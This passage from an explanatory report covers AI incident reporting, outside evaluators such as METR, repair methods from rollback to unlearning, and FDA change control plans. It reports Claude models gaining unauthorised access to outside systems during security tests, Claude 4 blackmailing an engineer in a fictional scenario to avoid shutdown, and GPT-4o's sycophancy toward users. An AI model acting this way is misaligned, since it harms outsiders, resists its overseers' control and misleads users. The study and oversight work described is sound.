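The study can't answer that question either, because reporters covering a chatbot's bad advice have little reason to describe the company's monitoring. The two percentages imply that 45 of the 480 cases, or 9.4%, showed at least partial compliance. The researchers would have found evidence in 10% of cases if 60% of the companies had monitored their systems and one report in six had mentioned it, or if only 10% had monitored them and every report had mentioned it. Mumtaz and colleagues were more careful with European data protection law, putting 92.2% of the 219 relevant cases in a category for insufficient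 evidence. Most of the 77.1% arguably belongs in that category too.

The gap between 87.5% and 5.3% is partly a product of the method. The software used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company had monitored its system, so detecting an incident internally itself counted as evidence of monitoring. A significance test shows that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap built into the method would pass that test too. The sample is also very small, with only 24 internally detected incidents, 21 of which counted as compliant.

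Companies may still find most of their own faults, even though outsiders detected 95% of these incidents. For example, companies might find 900 of their 1,000 faults and make five of those public, while outsiders expose the other 100. Outsiders would then account for 95% of the public record, although companies had found 90% of the faults. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents problems that companies find and fix quietly, and that better-run companies may be more likely to monitor. They also recommend checking their automated coding against experts' judgements.

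Their study does show that the public usually can't tell whether a company was monitoring a system that failed. A company's internal records are a better source for the share of faults that monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Automatic detection is useful, but a receiving body that received only automated reports from companies would miss many incidents.

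### Flaw reports from outsiders

A flaw report describes a fault that could cause harm, ideally before it does. Software security has a well-established procedure for such reports. A researcher privately tells the maker about the flaw, allows time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publishes the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the problem.

AI makes the procedure harder. Because a model's answers vary, a researcher has to report how often a prompt produces malware. The report also needs the version number, since the fault may disappear in one version and return in another before the deadline. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on other companies' models, so the researcher may have to contact several companies. And if the provider's terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, a researcher who reports a flaw could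 lose an account or face legal threats.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company affected. Companies have adopted parts of this. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Eight clearly offer bug bounties (payments for reporting faults), but only six clearly describe a channel for reporting problems, though the frameworks may leave out channels that exist. Bug bounties also tend to reward specific, repeatable exploits, so a user who suspects that CodeBot's code is slowly getting less secure may have nothing that qualifies.

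Government testers are in a stronger position. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis in October. Because the institute had run the tests, it had the full record and did not have to rely on the company's account, as regulators at first did with Cruise. Outside testers can also cause incidents, as this case shows, and the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

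### What a useful report contains

A report is of little use if its reader can't tell what changed. The European Commission's draft template has fields for the product's identification number and software version. The OECD's covers in more detail how people were using the system and whether several AI systems were involved. Sidhu and colleagues criticise some of the Commission's terms as unclear. For example, an incident's "end date" could be the day the company fixed the fault or the day the harm stopped. The Commission's template also concentrates on harmed users, so it would leave out the shoppers whose passwords CodeBot exposed, because they never used CodeBot.

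Sidhu and colleagues recommend a short initial report, followed by updates under the same reference number, with each answer marked as known, estimated or unknown. CodeBot's provider might know the manifest number of the first faulty version and the dates each group of customers received it, have only an estimate of the number of unsafe pages, and not know how many thefts had followed. This approach lets a company report quickly without pretending to be certain, and helps the authority see later what the company knew at the time.

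The company should also report how it found the fault, whether the affected versions are still in use, and which businesses have built products on them. With those answers, the authority can decide within a day whether other people need a warning. It can ask for conversations and training data later, and only if it decides to investigate.

### Four kinds of receiving body

A law also has to decide who reads the reports. The main possibilities differ as follows:

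| Body | Powers | Staff | Confidentiality | Why a company would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand records, order a correction or recall, and impose fines | Engineers, investigators and lawyers | Protects trade secrets, but can use what it learns against the company | To avoid a fine for staying silent |
| Shared clearing house | None over companies; it compares reports and issues warnings | Mainly analysts | Removes names before sharing reports | Protection from penalties, and early warning of faults found elsewhere |
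| Independent investigator | Demand evidence, establish causes and make recommendations | A small expert team that can rerun old versions | Sees private evidence and publishes its findings, which courts can't use to decide who pays | Its conclusions don't decide liability, and it can demand evidence if the company holds back |
| Contracted evaluator | Whatever the company grants | A few specialists with access to internal systems | The company may remove sensitive details | Credibility, and help with finding faults |

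Only regulators can force a company to repair a fault. According to CMS, Europe's national authorities can, under certain conditions, see a high-risk system's training data and source code. They can also order action against a system that complies with the AI Act but still endangers people, and anyone can complain to them. But providers report each incident to the authority in the country where it happened. If 270 similar incidents were spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, each authority would receive ten reports and might not notice a pattern.

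The Act's confidentiality rules also require authorities to delete data once they no longer need it. This is sensible for people's conversations, but authorities can detect a slow decline in a system's performance only by comparing new results with old ones. They should therefore keep the version numbers and failure rates after deleting the personal data.

A clearing house would let analysts see the whole pattern. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976, collecting confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others. It removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. Staffing a clearing house for AI would be affordable. If each report took 15 minutes to read, as most crash reports do for NHTSA's analysts, about 15 people could read 100,000 a year, though following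 them up would take more staff.

Anonymity would be harder than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers, and a report that describes the model in enough detail to be useful will often reveal whose it is. A clearing house might have to promise companies leniency, rather than anonymity, in return for prompt reports. It would also have no way to check whether a report understates a fault.

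An investigator modelled on the NTSB could check such a report. For incidents involving AI agents, Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for separately examining the system, including its training data, the context, such as a malicious instruction on a web page, and errors such as misunderstanding a request. The investigator would need the logs, the exact checkpoint and enough computing power to run it, which makes the approach too expensive for more than a few cases a year. An investigation also can't begin until someone notices a problem, so an investigator alone would do nothing about CodeBot's login pages.

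### METR as a contracted evaluator

AI companies have developed outside reporting furthest with contracted evaluators, mainly the non-profit METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. Because METR examined all four companies, it could notice problems they shared, as a clearing house would.

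METR's later work on Anthropic shows why an outside body needs private information. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) to be low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

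Readers of the internal version of the report saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic had a reason to withhold some details, because describing how to evade a monitor could help a person or a future model do so. An outside body can avoid most of that danger by reading such details in private and publishing its conclusion.

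But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's own document and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing and prompted only minor changes. Reviewers who only read a company's report can learn about weaknesses the company knows of, but not faults it has missed.

Giving an outside body wider access to a developer's records can help uncover incidents that the developer missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff found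 the missing transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It found the fourth incident because it had to assemble a complete set of records for someone else, and a legal duty to hand over records could have the same effect.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six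 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers.

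METR was free to state its main conclusions, to say that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Any law on evaluators should give them the same right. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know how much they have to take on trust.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The essay says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The essay appeared a month before the October terms, which improved METR's access but did not change who grants it.

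METR's ties to Anthropic matter, but they haven't stopped it from publishing unwelcome conclusions, even when Anthropic could have blocked them. The most serious objection is that METR lacks authority. If it found that a dangerous fault was spreading and Anthropic disagreed, it could publish its opinion but couldn't order a repair. A company under commercial pressure could also decline to renew the arrangement. A law could reduce both problems by requiring evaluators to send their unredacted findings to a regulator, and to tell it within days if a company cuts off their access.

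## Choosing a repair

An outside body may insist on a repair, but the provider usually has to choose which one. The options differ greatly in speed and side effects. The table lists seven, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are estimates for a service that runs on the provider's own servers, and they exclude most of the testing.

| Repair | How it works | Time to deploy | What it can reach | Side effects | How to undo it |
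|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable a feature | Engineers switch off a tool, the memory or a whole product | Minutes | Faults that depend on that feature | Customers lose its good uses too | Switch it on again |
| Roll back | Engineers restore an earlier version | Minutes if the old version is still running, otherwise about a day | Faults that a recent update introduced | Improvements disappear and old faults return | Release the newer version again |
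| Change the standing instructions | Engineers edit the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Behaviour the model can already produce | Unrelated answers may change | Restore the old text |
| Adjust a filter | Software blocks, rewrites or reroutes certain requests or answers | Hours to days | Faults a program can recognise | It stops some harmless requests and misses some harmful ones | Restore the old setting |
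| Fine-tune | The model trains on examples of better behaviour | Hours to weeks | Habits, including refusals | Other behaviour may get worse, and the repair may be too narrow | Restore the earlier checkpoint or remove the adapter |
| Edit or unlearn | Engineers change selected weights, or train the model to lose certain knowledge | Hours to weeks | Particular facts or skills | Related knowledge suffers, and removed knowledge may return | Restore the earlier checkpoint |
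| Retrain | Engineers repeat some or all of the training with better data or rewards | Weeks to months | Faults that began in training | High cost, and new faults anywhere | Keep the old model in service |

The four fastest repairs need no new training and are easy to undo, so a provider can use them before it understands the fault. But a new line in the system prompt has no effect if the model doesn't follow it, and it can make good answers worse, as Anthropic's word limits for Claude Code did in April 2026. A filter works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, but only if a program can recognise the fault. A program can spot unencrypted passwords in code fairly easily, but it has trouble telling flattery from deserved praise. Neither repair helps with weights that someone has downloaded, because whoever runs the copy chooses its prompt and filters.

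### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used two of the fast repairs in the days after an update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, much too agreeable. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the votes probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes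 prefer an agreeable answer.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update's maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that flattered ordinary users could pass them. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI discouraged it in its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see OpenAI release a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

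Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good results, including those from an A/B test, and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, but the A/B test was not good evidence against the testers' doubts, because users who enjoyed being flattered would have produced the same result.

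The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday a problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems, so the prompt change was the faster repair.

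Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and suggested that the differences might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency measure, so the differences may reflect only that edit.

OpenAI then promised to change its procedure. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. OpenAI would also add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy test would have caught this fault, but testers can also notice faults for which nobody has written a test, so letting their judgement block a release is the most useful of these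 changes.

### Why a fault in the weights isn't like a faulty line of code

An engineer can fix a program that stores passwords unencrypted by finding the line responsible and replacing it. Flattery in a language model can't be fixed this way, because training adjusts billions of weights together and each weight can affect many kinds of answer. The model's intermediate calculations are long lists of numbers, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call "opaque to a human reader" in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

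*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) shows that a fault can be spread across several layers of a model. Anand changed 1,000 facts in a model using a method that alters five layers, and the model became worse at judging documents on other subjects. Applying the change to any one layer alone caused almost none of this damage, so an engineer who checked the layers one at a time would have missed the fault. Applying it to all five together caused more than ten times the sum of their separate effects.

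Tools for diagnosis are improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe its internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information. This method helped Anthropic diagnose safety problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Engineers can use it to see what a model was representing when it misbehaved, but not to determine which weights to change or what else those changes would affect. In practice, they often look for the cause in the training data or the rewards, which people can read.

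### Fine-tuning and the danger of repairing only the test

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to a gap in the models' safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the scenario the model worked by itself with software tools.

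Training a model on examples of good behavior can work better when the AI in them also explains its ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples that included the AI's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

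But the models trained this way did not improve on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misconduct. In one respect, this was worse than no repair, because the training removed the test results as a warning sign of a broader fault while leaving most of that fault in place.

Examples in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better, though they looked quite unlike the test. With 3 million tokens of these, about a twenty-eighth as much material, the model did equally well on the test and better on the audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full process, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

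Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a single jailbreak, but a provider may not know whether a fault is narrow until it has tried to repair it. The researchers' success with advice didn't solve the general problem either. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has made finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour one of its priorities.

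Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) offer more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to repair ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip for each attempt. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

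Differences in the available tests help reconcile these results. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had good public tests, and the agents had to improve several tests at once while largely preserving the model's other abilities, so a method that suited only one test would have scored poorly. A provider that can measure a fault in several ways therefore has a good chance of repairing it quickly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so it would have had to build some first.

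Fine-tuning can also damage ordinary performance. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that retrains small models automatically. On one test, the system added 17 examples to correct the last two failures, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. It then restored the previous version instead of adding more examples to make up for the loss.

Repeated repairs can bring old faults back. *ESCROW* (2026) tested this by replaying feedback from an agent that handles company workflows, in four rounds of 210 cases. When the maintenance system kept no record of the cases it had already fixed, its success on past cases fell from 85.7% to 70%. When it kept those cases and checked every revision against them, its success on past cases stayed near 84%, and it learned from new cases about as well as it did without the record. Keeping such a record takes few resources, and every provider that patches its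 system regularly should do it.

### The side effects of editing and unlearning

If a model has learned one wrong fact, retraining it on thousands of examples seems excessive. Researchers can instead edit the fact directly, either by calculating a small change to a few layers or by training an adapter on that fact alone. They usually check that the model gives the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and that its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

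Anand shows that an edited model can pass all three checks and still be worse. The experiment used questions that the original model answered correctly and that had nothing to do with the edits. Each came with a document asserting a different answer, which in some cases was a genuine update and in others was false. Anand then measured

M = log P(document's answer) − log P(remembered answer)

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. If M is high, the model follows the document, and if it is low, the model keeps its original answer. M should vary a lot, because some documents deserve more trust than others and the model knows some facts better than others. After 1,000 edits with a gently trained adapter, the spread of M across facts had shrunk by 36% for false documents. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

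The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed at 62.75%. But the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the edits had caused some general damage that the exam didn't detect. This damage doesn't explain the whole effect, because random changes to the weights that made text prediction almost as bad did less harm to the model's judgement of documents, even though they cut the exam score to 37.25%.

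Anand also gave the edited model a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. Its accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 59.2% before the edits. Three other combinations of model and editing method, out of the five that Anand tried, fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, although every edit had succeeded. These were small models, and the results are weak evidence about the effect of a single edit. But a provider that corrected 20 facts a week would make 1,000 edits in less than a year.

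One explanation is that a few directions in each layer's weights have an unusually large effect on the model's general abilities, and repeated edits gradually disrupt those directions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that protecting them largely preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. The damage also depends on the training method. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports that one method of teaching a model facts that had changed over time halved its score on facts that hadn't changed, from about 0.30 to 0.15, while a form of reinforcement learning avoided this loss.

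Engineers can also design a model to be easier to edit. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses a model that keeps some of its knowledge in a separate memory, indexed by short sequences of words, and edits only that memory. After 5,000 edits, the model retained over 96% of its average score on six general tasks. This is a good result, but Anand's findings suggest that a model could lose judgement without scoring lower on general tasks. The method also works only on models that have such a memory.

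For most factual mistakes, giving the model a correct document to consult is safer than changing its weights. *MedKIT* (2026) compared methods of adding medical knowledge and found that editing the weights harmed the model's knowledge of related facts and its general abilities, while supplying documents did negligible harm. The two methods may not combine well, because an edited model may be worse at deciding when to believe the document.

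Unlearning has the harder aim of removing knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making a weapon. The removal is often incomplete. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, point out that removed facts can reappear when someone asks a reworded or indirect question, that unlearning can also erase unrelated knowledge, and that existing tests miss both problems. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that recovered removed information by translating a question or adding a jailbreak. It also examines how later training on harmless material can bring the information back. This weakness is especially serious in a system that keeps training on user data, because the information could return without an attack.

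Anthropic has studied a training method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to particular modules, so that engineers can switch those modules off instead of removing the knowledge after training. A provider could then disable dangerous knowledge almost as easily as it disables a tool, but only in a model it had trained this way from the beginning.

### What a rollback loses and what it leaves behind

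OpenAI's rollback worked well because the faulty update was only a few days old. Suppose a company with a five-hour release cycle discovers a fault that began three weeks ago. It has released about 100 checkpoints since then, and restoring the last checkpoint from before the fault would discard everything useful the model has learned since.

Subtracting the bad update may not repair the model if training has continued since. Suppose the original weights were w, the bad update changed them by a, and later training changed them by b. The current weights are w + a + b, so subtracting a leaves w + b. But later training produced b in a model that already included a, so b may have a different effect without a. Some of the changes in b may even have compensated for the fault.

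Repeating the later training from the old checkpoint is safer but slower. It is also difficult for a system like Composer, because Cursor's method needs reactions to the current model's actions, but the saved reactions came from versions that had the fault. The company would have to release the restored model and collect new reactions, or use a training method that works with old data.

Later training sometimes repairs earlier damage, but a provider can't rely on it. *ContinualDrive* (2026) trained driving planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of driving situations in different orders. For one planner, a single group caused most of the damage wherever it came in the order. The next update largely undid the damage in two of the orders, but when the harmful group came last, there was no later update to undo it. Training only an adapter made the damage about twice as bad.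 Mixing in old examples prevented the damage, except when the harmful group came first and there were none to mix in.

Unlearning can also erase useful updates. Many methods train the model to lose the unwanted knowledge while keeping its other answers close to those of a reference copy. If that copy is older than a useful update, the training penalizes the update's effects and reverses them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that models learned new tasks better after unlearning when the reference copy had received the same update.

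Rolling back a model's weights does not remove its saved memories. A sycophantic model might have saved a note that a user's business plan was excellent, and the restored model would read that note in the next conversation. OpenAI found that users' memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) observes that engineers can delete such notes. To delete the right ones, they need to know which version of the model wrote each note.

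Other people's work may also depend on the faulty version. *Work Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose new forecasting method changes a budget estimate that another team is already using. It recommends linking each result to the data and assumptions behind it, so that people can tell which calculations to repeat and which approvals to reconsider. Without those links, finding the faulty version's mistakes can take months, even if the company restores the old agent in a day.

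### Repairing CodeBot's login pages

CodeBot now stores passwords unencrypted in 8% of its login pages, or 16,000 of the 200,000 it writes each month. Its provider should begin by reducing the harm with repairs it can easily reverse. Disabling login pages would work but would also block 184,000 safe ones. If a new line in the system prompt halved the number of unsafe pages to 8,000, and a filter caught 90% of the rest, only 800 would get through. If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the safe pages, CodeBot would have to rewrite about 1,900 of them, which is little extra work.

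Engineers should rerun saved requests, restoring the old system prompt, tools and weights one at a time. If only the old weights make the fault disappear, the weight update probably caused it.

A rollback is a poor choice here because the fault grew by about one percentage point a month. Going back one month would only reduce it to 7%. Going back six months would restore the original 2%, but customers would lose those months of improvements, including repairs to other security faults. If a single update last week had caused the whole rise, a rollback would be the best repair.

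The provider should next correct the reward that the model gets when programmers keep its code. Otherwise, further training will gradually undo any other repair. The new reward could include a penalty whenever a security scanner finds a serious weakness in the code.

Editing wouldn't suit this fault, because CodeBot probably still has the knowledge it needs to encrypt a password, so there is no wrong fact to replace. Unlearning could do harm, because CodeBot has to recognise unencrypted passwords in order to warn programmers about them. That leaves fine-tuning the current checkpoint with the corrected reward. The training examples should cover many security decisions and explain the reasons for them, although Kutasov and colleagues tested explanations on ethical dilemmas and not on code. The examples should also include faults that the provider fixed earlier. Engineers should keep some kinds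 of insecure code, such as badly protected file uploads, out of training and use them as a test.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple condition for deciding whether the tests are good enough to choose between candidate repairs. Let π be the chance that a candidate is beneficial, G its average gain if it is, and L the average loss if it isn't. If the tests accept a share α of the good candidates and β of the bad ones, accepting what passes does more good than harm on average when

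παG > (1 − π)βL

Suppose that 60% of candidate repairs are good and each prevents 10,000 unsafe pages a month, while each of the others adds 20,000. A test that accepts 90% of the good repairs and 30% of the bad ones gives an average monthly gain of 5,400 pages per candidate and an average loss of 2,400. A second test that also accepts 30% of the bad repairs could cut the loss to 720 if the two tests' errors are independent, but the loss stays at 2,400 if both accept the same bad repairs. Another set of login pages would probably miss the same faults as the first, so the file-upload test is the better addition.

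If fine-tuning improves the login pages but not the file uploads, the fault is broader than it looked. The provider should then go back to the six-month-old checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected reward, which could take weeks. The filter can stay on in the meantime, but engineers need to test the model without it so that the filter doesn't affect the results.

None of these repairs changes the unsafe pages that customers have already put online. The provider has to find those pages in its interaction records and tell their owners to fix the code. It should also delete any saved notes in which CodeBot treated unencrypted passwords as acceptable.

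## Deciding which updates need approval before release

CodeBot's provider can write a filter and a new line for the system prompt within hours, and together they would cut unsafe login pages from 16,000 a month to 800. If an outside authority had to approve both first and took 30 days, CodeBot would write about 15,200 extra unsafe pages during the wait. Reviewing every version would also end training like Cursor's. A five-hour cycle produces about 1,750 versions a year, and reviewing them at 40 hours each would take about 39 full-time reviewers for a single product.

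Without review, a company can make many small changes and end up selling a system that nobody outside the company has assessed. Regulators of medical devices and cars faced this problem before AI regulators did. Most of them let makers release some updates without permission and require approval for the rest, so it matters a lot who decides which updates need approval.

### Agreeing the changes in advance

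The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a maker changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For an AI device, that can mean an application for every important retraining. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. The first plans appeared in 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress passed a law authorizing them in December 2022.

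The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. An August 2025 version has since replaced it.

The description of modifications lists each change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The maker must say how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version or each will get its own, and whether a person or software will release the updates. If software will release them, the FDA suggests "guardrails" that limit how far the updates can go. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

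The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last version. The maker also has to explain how it will inform users and watch for problems, and the FDA asks whether it has criteria for rolling back an update.

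If a new version fails its tests, the maker must record the failure and not release the change. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that the final guidance applies this rule only to failures the maker can't resolve. If the maker finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, it can test again. That is reasonable when a hospital has sent corrupted images, but a maker under pressure could be tempted to blame an unrelated cause without enough evidence.

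The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes could affect one another, and their cumulative effect.

A maker that departs from its plan is generally selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court to stop the sales. Even a small departure can count. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company would need a new application because it retrained its software for recommending ventilator settings as its plan allowed, but had to use a different standard for judging the right answer.

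### A plan for an X-ray model

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. Its maker wants the model to find more misplaced tubes and work with more X-ray machines. The FDA gives no figures, so the figures in this version of the plan are invented.

| Part of the plan | Finding more misplaced tubes | Adding X-ray machines |
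|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | The share of misplaced tubes found rises from 85% to at least 90% | The device accepts the same type of image from other makers' machines |
| Data | New X-rays from 20 hospitals, each marked by three radiologists | X-rays from each new machine, marked in the same way |
| Test | X-rays from five other hospitals; false alarms no more than 1 percentage point above the original version's rate | Results no more than 2 points worse than on the original machines |
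| Main risk | The new version could do worse on children, so the maker scores them separately | Different image processing could hide the tube |
| Release | An engineer approves it, and hospitals receive the new figures | Hospitals receive an updated list of machines |

The impact assessment has to consider the two changes together. A model retrained mostly on images from the old machines might find more tubes overall but get worse on images from the new machines, so the maker should repeat the machine tests after each retraining.

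This maker could retrain its model every five hours, but it can't update the device that often because it needs evidence that each new version is better. It needs about 680 X-rays of misplaced tubes per version to reliably detect a rise from 85% to 90%, according to the formula for comparing two versions. If the test hospitals take 500 X-rays a day and 3% show a misplaced tube, collecting 680 would take about 45 days. Even if giving both versions the same X-rays halved the number needed, collecting a fresh test set would take about three weeks.

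If the maker used the same images to teach the model to recognise a collapsed lung, the FDA would require a new application because the plan doesn't mention collapsed lungs. This would be true even if the model recognised them as accurately as it finds misplaced tubes. Missing 10% of misplaced tubes may be acceptable in a tool that only reorders a queue, but the same miss rate for collapsed lungs could be much more dangerous if doctors came to rely on the tool.

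In another of the FDA's examples, a maker discovers a new function by accident. It retrains an intensive-care alarm to detect patients who are becoming unstable, then notices that the model can also predict instability before it starts. The maker must submit a new application before it can add prediction to the device's approved uses.

Limiting what a company claims for its product works for an alarm, which does only what its maker has connected it to do. It would work less well for a chatbot. If CodeBot becomes better at breaking into software, users can ask it to do that even if its provider doesn't advertise the ability. A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to limit what the model can do as well as what the company claims for it.

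### Whether the FDA has authorised a device that learns in use

In November 2024, Jessica Paulsen, an FDA digital health official, told an advisory committee that the agency had authorised change control plans but not yet any adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported. No authorisation of an adaptive device was publicly known by early December 2026. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) may describe an ordinary change control plan, despite its title, since its summary says only that developers no longer have to "restart the bureaucratic clock". Under such a plan, engineers may still retrain, test and release every version themselves.

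Even these plans are still uncommon. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised that quarter, and only 12 of their records mention a plan.

The FDA has begun to ask whether its approach suits generative AI, which produces text or images. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it said that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual testing to be practical, as quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The options for controlling changes run from a note in the maker's own records to FDA authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Change control plans are one possibility in between.

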